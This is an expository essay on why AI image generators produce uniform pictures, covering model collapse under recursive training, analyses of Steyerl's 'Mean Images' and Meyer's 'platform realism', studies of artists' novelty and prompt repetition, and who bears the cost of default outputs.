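Variety can disappear through chance alone. Suppose one house in 100 has a dome, and each new model learns only from 100 pictures generated by the previous one. Even if every model copies the proportions of its training set perfectly, the chance that the first 100 pictures include no dome is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. If that happens, later models have no domes to learn from. According to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues found that, in practice, models trained on other models'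 data forget improbable events and the defects are irreversible.

Common features drift too. If p is the original share of gabled roofs and each generation trains on n pictures, the variance of the share after t generations is

p(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − 1/n)^t]

With p = 0.6 and 100 pictures per generation, the typical change after 100 generations is 39 percentage points, up or down. With a million pictures per generation, it is half a point. Chance therefore has little effect on common features in a large collection, though it can still remove very rare ones. Real models also add errors, which more pictures may not correct.

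Alemohammad and colleagues compared image generators retrained on generated images alone, on generated images plus a fixed set of real ones, and on generated images plus fresh real ones in every generation. Without enough fresh real images, either quality or variety declined over the generations.

In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) trained a new diffusion model from scratch in each generation, using only the previous generation's images. Handwritten digits stayed legible but became repetitive. With photographs from five ImageNet categories, the objects became mostly unrecognisable within five generations, and the pictures ended as simple textures or blobs of colour. These results look nothing like the polished scenes from the caption loop, where SDXL's ability to generate images was the same in round 100 as in round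 1.

Vats and colleagues also ran a loop that used no text and did not retrain the model. The model drew each new picture from a numerical summary of the previous one. The ImageNet pictures kept rough traces of their category, but the objects became tangled together. A loop can therefore lose its subject when pictures pass through a numerical summary, not only when they pass through written descriptions.

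Collapse can also make outputs spread out instead of bunching together. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) retrained diffusion models on artificial data with several clusters. When only 10% of each training set was fresh, the samples gradually spread out as errors built up, and the models lost the original clusters by blurring them rather than returning to one.

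### Distilling a house style

In *Midjourney Distilled*, Disley (2024) deliberately retrained a model on its own images to bring out its default look. Midjourney's own model is not available for retraining, so Disley used a version of SDXL that an enthusiast had adapted to imitate it. In each cycle, the model generated images from the same 2,000 prompts from Midjourney users, a program captioned them, and Disley trained a new LoRA on the captioned images. Colours and textures became less varied from cycle to cycle.

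Disley compares the method to Alvin Lucier's *I Am Sitting in a Room* (1969), in which Lucier plays a recording of speech into a room and re-records it until only the room's resonant tones remain. The retrained model is supposed to reveal Midjourney's "house style" in the same way. Lucier's piece also inspired the work of Vats and colleagues.

The analogy may be too strong, because a room has fixed resonances, whereas each cycle of training can introduce new errors. The model was also only an imitation of Midjourney. Disley judged the narrowing by eye. An earlier trial without prompts produced decaying cities and overgrown woodland, so the result also depends on what the model has to draw. Disley set out to comment on sameness but found some of the final images novel and interesting, perhaps because an exaggerated default can look unfamiliar.

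### Keeping real images in the mix

Disley discarded the earlier images after each cycle, as did Vats and colleagues. Researchers call this "replace". In the alternative, "accumulate", each model trains on the original real images plus everything generated since. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that, under certain conditions, accumulation keeps a model's error from growing without limit.

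The house example shows why. Suppose the collection starts with 100 real photographs and gains 100 generated pictures in every generation. The first batch makes up half of the new collection but the 99th only a hundredth, so a chance imbalance in a later batch has less effect. Even added together, these shrinking effects typically move the share of gabled roofs by less than 4 percentage points however long the process continues, compared with 39 points after 100 generations of replacement.

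By the hundredth generation, real photographs make up only about 1% of the collection. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) similarly concludes that estimates for data with a bell-shaped distribution can stay sound even as the real share of the data approaches zero.

Accumulation is less effective against errors that always go in the same direction. Guidance can make a model draw gables more often than they appear in its training images. If every model does this, each new batch adds to the surplus, and the share of gables keeps rising, though more slowly as the collection grows.

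## What averaged images mean for visual culture

Later critics of generated images often build on *Mean Images*, a 2023 essay in which Steyerl argues that image generators turn averages into norms. She calls generated pictures "statistical renderings" because they refer to what is probable rather than to an object that stood in front of a camera. In her view, these pictures converge on the average and therefore represent the norm, so a picture of a person shows how society sees that person.

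The search engine Have I Been Trained? found several photographs of the artist Hito Steyerl in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. When Steyerl asked the model for "an image of hito steyerl", it produced an unflattering face of indefinite age. Steyerl's essay describes the result as society's view of the artist, seen through "a filter of average internet garbage".

One picture is weak evidence of a social filter. Another seed might have produced a different face, and the model may have learned little about Steyerl's name. A better test would be to generate a few hundred portraits with her name and a few hundred with an invented one, then compare both sets with the photographs in the training data. If the faces generated with her name were consistently older or coarser than those in the other set and in the photographs, the idea of a social filter would have some support.

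The first premise is mostly true. A generated picture of a house doesn't have to depict a particular house, as a photograph does. But painters can also invent houses, so this distinguishes generated images from photographs, not from pictures in general.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of average. Generators return neither pixel means nor the images with the highest probability density, so Steyerl's comparison of generated images to Galton's blurred composites is not literally accurate. The experiments on defaults give good support to the weaker claim that generators return common or conventional kinds of image too often.

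The third premise is about people, so measuring a model can't establish it. Someone could see a thousand generated villages with a church in the middle and still know that many villages have none. To test the premise, researchers would have to show one group a narrow range of pictures and another group a varied one, then ask both what they consider normal. Steyerl's essay reports no such experiment.

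### How an average can be an outlier

Steyerl also notices that although the pictures come from averages, they converge on "extreme and unattainable outliers", such as anorexic body ideals. This seems to contradict the second premise.

The contradiction disappears if the photographs are unrepresentative. Suppose women's waists in some country follow a bell curve with a mean of 90 cm and a standard deviation of 13 cm, but the photographs captioned "woman" mostly show fashion models, whose waists average 62 cm. A picture that matched the average photograph would show a woman with a smaller waist than about 98% of the women in the country. Guidance and preference tuning could then make her even thinner. Steyerl asks "Whose mean?", and in this example it is the mean of advertising photographs.

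The rest of the essay concerns labour, and its argument would hold even if generated images were perfectly varied. Steyerl writes that companies pay people to sort through violent and abusive material to train software to block it, and quotes a migrant worker in Germany who needed therapy after doing this work. Efforts to reduce bias can also have unintended uses. Researchers used a Microsoft face collection that included Steyerl's name to make face recognition more accurate for non-white people, and Steyerl believes a Chinese surveillance company then used the results.

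### 31,200 portraits

In *An Incredibly Average Face*, Hartmann drew on the idea of mean images to investigate how a generator depicts beauty. Every prompt had the form "a portrait of a {beauty descriptor} {object}, {style}". The object could be a face, a woman, a person or a non-binary person, and the style could be professional photography or a baroque oil painting. A script ran each of 780 prompts with 40 random seeds, producing 31,200 images in under 36 hours.

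There are too many portraits to compare one by one, so Hartmann built a browser that filters them by seed, object, style and beauty word. Hartmann also arranged all 780 images from a single seed in a three-dimensional grid and made 786 collages. Each collage joins pieces of portraits that differ in only one respect, so one side of a face might be "beautiful" and the other "ugly".

Images from the same seed had similar compositions. Changing the style or the beauty word worked more like a filter, and some portraits of a woman from one seed could have been photographs of the same person with different editing. In every style, the difference between "beautiful" and "ugly" seemed to depend heavily on how young the skin looked. In the photographic style, "beautiful" also made the pictures soft and blurry, while "ugly" gave them more contrast.

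A text-to-image model learns the word "average" from captions, just as it learns "baroque". A prompt for an "incredibly average face" therefore produces the kind of face that people describe that way, rather than a computed average of faces.

Hartmann judged the pictures by eye and had not seen all of them. The design allows a stronger test, because every beauty word appears with every seed, object and style. An age-estimation program could measure how many years younger the word "beautiful" makes a face look when nothing else in the prompt changes. The observation about skin agrees with what Mannering and colleagues measured in tuned models, whose faces became younger and more feminine. Both results fit Steyerl's remark about outliers better than the claim that generators signal the mean.

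### Approval instead of averages

In the essay *“Platform Realism”. AI Image Synthesis and the Rise of Generic Visual Content*, published in the journal *Transbordeur*, Roland Meyer explains differently why generated images look generic. Meyer agrees that they are statistical but adds that companies optimise them for approval, and borrows Jacob Birken's term "platform realism" for the resulting style, which has three sources.

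Generated images look stereotypical partly because they have to match words. A generated park has to be recognisable as a park, so it looks like a stock photograph, which illustrates a concept and seldom records an event. Somaini (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Images* that a model can only learn from images that someone has linked to words. The experiments on captions complicate this, because a model's default often comes from features that nobody put into words.

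Generated images also drift toward what customers find plausible. Companies filter training images by predicted attractiveness, then record which outputs people enlarge, share and like. When Meyer gave Midjourney the prompt "family" in March 2023, version 5 produced stock-photo families with some ethnic diversity. When Meyer repeated the prompt in June with version 5.2, whiteness was the norm again. Meyer infers that customers had disliked the added diversity.

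That inference is weak because it rests on one prompt and two small sets of pictures, and Midjourney could have changed its training data or guidance for other reasons. Work on preference tuning gives better support for the general mechanism. Such tuning can make a minority feature the default if raters like it, which averaging cannot explain.

Finally, Meyer says that the style is structurally nostalgic, because a model learns only from images made before its training ended. His examples are Bennett Miller's sepia pictures, which a New York gallery exhibited in 2023, and Boris Eldagsen's imitation of a 1940s photograph, which won a photography prize that Eldagsen then refused. Both artists chose an old-fashioned look, so the pictures reveal more about their taste than about the model. Meyer also discusses the viral picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket, which combined familiar things in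 a way few people had imagined, so a model limited by old material can still produce new combinations.

The essay connects this to platform capitalism, in which companies profit by collecting data on what users do. Every picture also tests what users want, and the company learns something even when a user discards it. If a company tunes one model to everybody's combined reactions, images could converge. The same data could instead let the company learn each customer's taste separately, in which case pictures might become less varied within each person's feed rather than across the public.

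### Has visual culture already stagnated?

In an article that Fortune republished in January 2026, Ahmed Elgammal, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, concludes that cultural stagnation is "already happening". Elgammal's main evidence is the loop experiment, in which the pictures narrowed to a few generic scenes through repeated use alone. Elgammal argues that culture increasingly passes through similar chains, in which software turns images into text and text into images, ranks the results, and offers people a choice among them.

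The loop experiment supports the claim that narrowing can begin before any retraining, but it provides very little evidence about culture. The chains ran for up to 1,000 rounds without a person choosing, correcting or rejecting anything, while most generated pictures probably go through one or two rounds. Elgammal concedes that stagnation is not inevitable and elsewhere in the article calls it "a real risk", which is much more cautious than the article's last line.

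To show that stagnation has begun, researchers would need to measure the variety of images in circulation, including those made without AI, from well before 2022 until now. They would have to compare pictures of the same subjects, since a flood of new Christmas cards would change the mix of images even if every card were different. They would also need a comparison group of places or trades that adopted generators late, because visual fashions were already converging and diverging before these tools existed. They should also weight pictures by how often people see them, because images that sit unseen on a server affect culture less than an advertisement at a bus stop.

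*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports a large study in which people wrote stories and scientific hypotheses. Individual work improved and took less effort, but variety across the group declined as more members used the same AI agent. Part of the research on images could use a similar design, giving illustrators the same brief and varying the share who use an image generator.

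### What happened on an art platform

The closest thing to such evidence for images comes from Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*. They followed 31,076 artists on one platform from August 2021 to December 2023 and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar artists who didn't. They extracted each work's subject as text and mapped it to a point, with similar subjects close together. They then drew the smallest shape without dents that enclosed all the points and counted the works at its corners as novel.

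After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in late 2022, the shape for artists who adopted AI grew faster than the shape for those who didn't, and it had more corners. At first, a few prolific artists supplied many of the new corners. Contributions later became more evenly spread, and the top 10% of adopters' share of the corners fell from nearly 35% before the tools appeared to about 23% by the end of 2023. Among artists who didn't adopt AI, the top 10% kept more than 30%.

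Artists who adopted AI produced more novel works, but the share of their works that were novel fell. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to higher output and found no sign that working with AI helped beyond that. Suppose an artist used to make 10 pictures a year, two of them novel, and now makes 40, four of them novel. The platform gains two novel pictures a year, but a visitor who browses the artist's work at random finds one in 10 novel instead of one in five. Whether this counts as stagnation depends on how well people can find the novel ones.

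The measure can also overstate variety, because a few unusual works can stretch the outer shape while most of the others cluster in the middle. And because the researchers compared subjects in words, it would count a hundred different subjects in the same glossy style as varied. Boston University's *Eric Zhou, Dokyun Lee (2024). Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which the most novel subjects became more novel after artists adopted AI, while average novelty declined. Zhou and Lee also measured style from the pixels, and found that both average and peak novelty fell. So the evidence from artists suggests a wider range of subjects in a narrower range of styles, at least up to 2023.

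De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) combined 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning that work made with AI was more uniform by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI-assisted result would be more uniform than an unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

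Only a small part of this research concerns images. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the meta-analysis covered writing, idea generation, open-ended thinking exercises and visual art, but that most of the studies used text-based tools. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) also describes the research on visual art as a smaller body of work. The homogenizing effect was strongest for idea generation with specific constraints, such as improving public transport. Someone who commissions a picture for a given purpose also works within constraints, so a larger effect there is plausible, but the meta-analysis doesn't establish it.

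De Rooij and Biskjaer describe the change as a "reorganization of creative diversity" instead of a loss of creativity. They drew on only a few studies for their results on real-world work and on whether the effect persists after people stop using AI.

### What users ask for

Some of the sameness in generated images comes from people who request the same things. For all the pictures that a model makes,

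total variety = variety between prompts + average variety within a prompt

This holds exactly if one measures variety as variance. The model draws gabled roofs for 95% of "a house" prompts and flat roofs for 98% of prompts that ask for them. If half of its users ask for a flat roof, about half of all the pictures show one. If only 2% ask, 93% of the pictures show gabled roofs.

McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024), in *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, analysed more than 3 million prompts from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The table leaves out requests to enlarge a finished picture, and its percentages for artists are shares of the prompts that name somebody.

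| | Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Midjourney, 2022 | Midjourney, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,528,513 | 145,080 | 936,589 |
| Users | 10,173 | 1,681 | 34,429 |
| Most frequent phrase | highly detailed (11.2%) | cinematic (7.2%) | white background (2.8%) |
| Most frequently named artist | Greg Rutkowski (9.6%) | Craig Mullins (4.1%) | Wes Anderson (0.5%) |

Users mostly added words about surface appearance, such as "8k" and "photorealistic". McCormack and colleagues conclude that most people want "more of the same". Yet the table shows that as the number of users grew, their requests became less concentrated on a few phrases and artists. Many users copied the same ones in 2022, but a year later no phrase or name was nearly as dominant.

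Developers were partly responsible for the early conformity. The first guides to Stable Diffusion included phrases such as "trending on artstation", which refers to a portfolio site for commercial artists, because these phrases improved the model's pictures. Newer models no longer required them, and people stopped using them.

The researchers also used a model to caption 536,014 Midjourney images that users had chosen to enlarge. The most common subjects were "woman", in 22.3% of the images, and "man", in 16.2%. The researchers say that most of the images are close-ups or medium shots of young women, which is more than these figures support. Users do seem to favour portraits of women, though, so even a perfectly varied model would have produced many of them.

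De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied almost 6 million prompts dating from October 2023 to April 2024 from CivitAI, a site where people share adapted versions of Stable Diffusion. They report that 40% to 50% of each month's prompts were exact repeats, though their monthly counts imply a rise from 40% to 55%. After removing repeats, they compared the first 20 words of about 2.5 million prompts and found that 66.8% were nearly the same as another prompt.

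People who repeated prompts in every month they were active made up 47% of users and wrote 72% of the distinct prompts, while those who never repeated one made up 39% and wrote 3%. This contrast is weaker evidence about people's imagination than it seems, because the second group wrote only about four prompts each, compared with 80 in the first, and so had far fewer chances to repeat themselves.

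Prompt vocabulary narrowed sharply after February 2024, with the effective number of words in use falling from about 3,500 to below 2,000. Software was again part of the cause. A new family of models called Pony Diffusion worked best with fixed quality tags such as "score_9", and combinations of these tags, previously absent, appeared in about 40% of February's prompts.

The images also became less varied at the same time. Within groups of related prompts, image similarity had a correlation of 0.33 with overlap in wording and 0.43 with closeness in meaning. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in image similarity that each would account for, which is 11% for wording and 18% for meaning. The rest must come from other factors, including the choice of model and its settings. Some images also had features nobody had requested, such as blue eyes on women whose prompts specified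 only blonde hair.

So users contribute to the sameness, but neither study can show how much. CivitAI has a lot of erotic and anime-style material, and its users may want consistency more than most people do. Experiments that send one fixed prompt many times, such as those on GPT Image 2, exclude differences between users' prompts and still find little variety. To measure how much users and models each contribute, researchers would have to send a representative sample of real prompts to several models, repeat each prompt many times, and calculate both terms of the formula.

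### Conventions before image generators

People made conventional pictures long before AI. Dutch painters of the 17th century sold tavern and skating scenes by the thousand, and stock agencies offer many photographs of handshakes. Meyer compares generated images with stock photography and with socialist realism, which also presented ideas as scenes. Visual culture loses little if a company replaces a stock photograph of a handshake with a generated one.

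The effect of a generated image depends on the picture it replaces. A restaurant that used to photograph its own food loses something when it generates a picture of a burrito, because even a bad photograph showed that restaurant's burrito. Replacing stock photographs reduces the number of independent sources, because a stock library search returns work by many photographers, who shot different people in different rooms with different cameras, while ten requests to one generator return ten draws from the same distribution. None of these critics compared stock photographs with generated images, though it would be easy to take the top ten stock photographs for each of a few hundred searches, generate ten images for the same terms, and compute the similarity scores within each set.

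Conventional pictures are also useful. A flash card for teaching the word "chair" should show an ordinary chair, and a designer who needs a clear icon wants a familiar image. McCormack and colleagues found many requests for Christmas cards and colouring books, and three-quarters of the Midjourney users in 2023 entered fewer than 15 prompts. Such people may be happy with the default. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic say that standard phrases help beginners on CivitAI get good pictures reliably.

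People who want something other than a generator's default look can often ask for it, and skill helps. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (2025) compared professional artists with laypeople and found that the artists' expertise carried over to image generators. This weakens the claim that generators impose one look on everybody, but it also means that the people best able to avoid the default are those who could already make pictures without a generator.

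### Who has to ask

A default saves effort for people who want it, but others have to do more work to get what they want. Suppose 100 people ask for a picture of breakfast without further detail, and 70 want bacon and eggs while 30 want rice porridge. The table shows how many would not get what they wanted on the first try.

| What the product returns | Of the 70 who want bacon and eggs | Of the 30 who want porridge |
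|---|---|---|
| One picture, always bacon and eggs | 0 | 30 |
| One picture, bacon and eggs 70% of the time | 21 | 21 |
| Four pictures, each bacon and eggs 70% of the time | 1 | 7 |
| Four pictures, each bacon and eggs 95% of the time | 0 | 24 |

With a single picture, the fixed default disappoints 30 people, all of them in the minority. A varied model that matches the proportions disappoints 42, split evenly between the minority and the majority. With four pictures, the varied model disappoints fewer people in both groups, and only eight have to ask again. The collapsed model still disappoints 30, because its extra pictures repeat the default. Developers can therefore defend a strong default much more easily in a product that returns one image than in one that returns four.

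Asking for something other than the default is also harder for some people than for others. Participants in the workshops by Kiden and colleagues needed several tries to get a north-east Indian breakfast, and naming a place can bring up a caricature of it. In the collections that McCormack and colleagues studied, more than 99% of the prompts were in English, so hardly anyone asked for local dishes or buildings in the language that has names for them. When a model can't follow a request at all, as with clock times in some current models, even a skilled user can't get past the default by rewording it.

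Someone who sees a generated picture of their city in a brochure had no chance to ask for what it leaves out, because someone else wrote the prompt. That person may not have noticed anything missing.

Software can reduce the effort of diversifying images. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* describes a tool that generates a set of images, charts how often each version of a chosen feature appears, and lets the user drag the bars to the proportions they want. It then writes new prompts to match. The eight people who tried it found it easier to diversify their images than before. They still had to choose which features to vary, and the tool's suggestions were limited to what the underlying model could draw.
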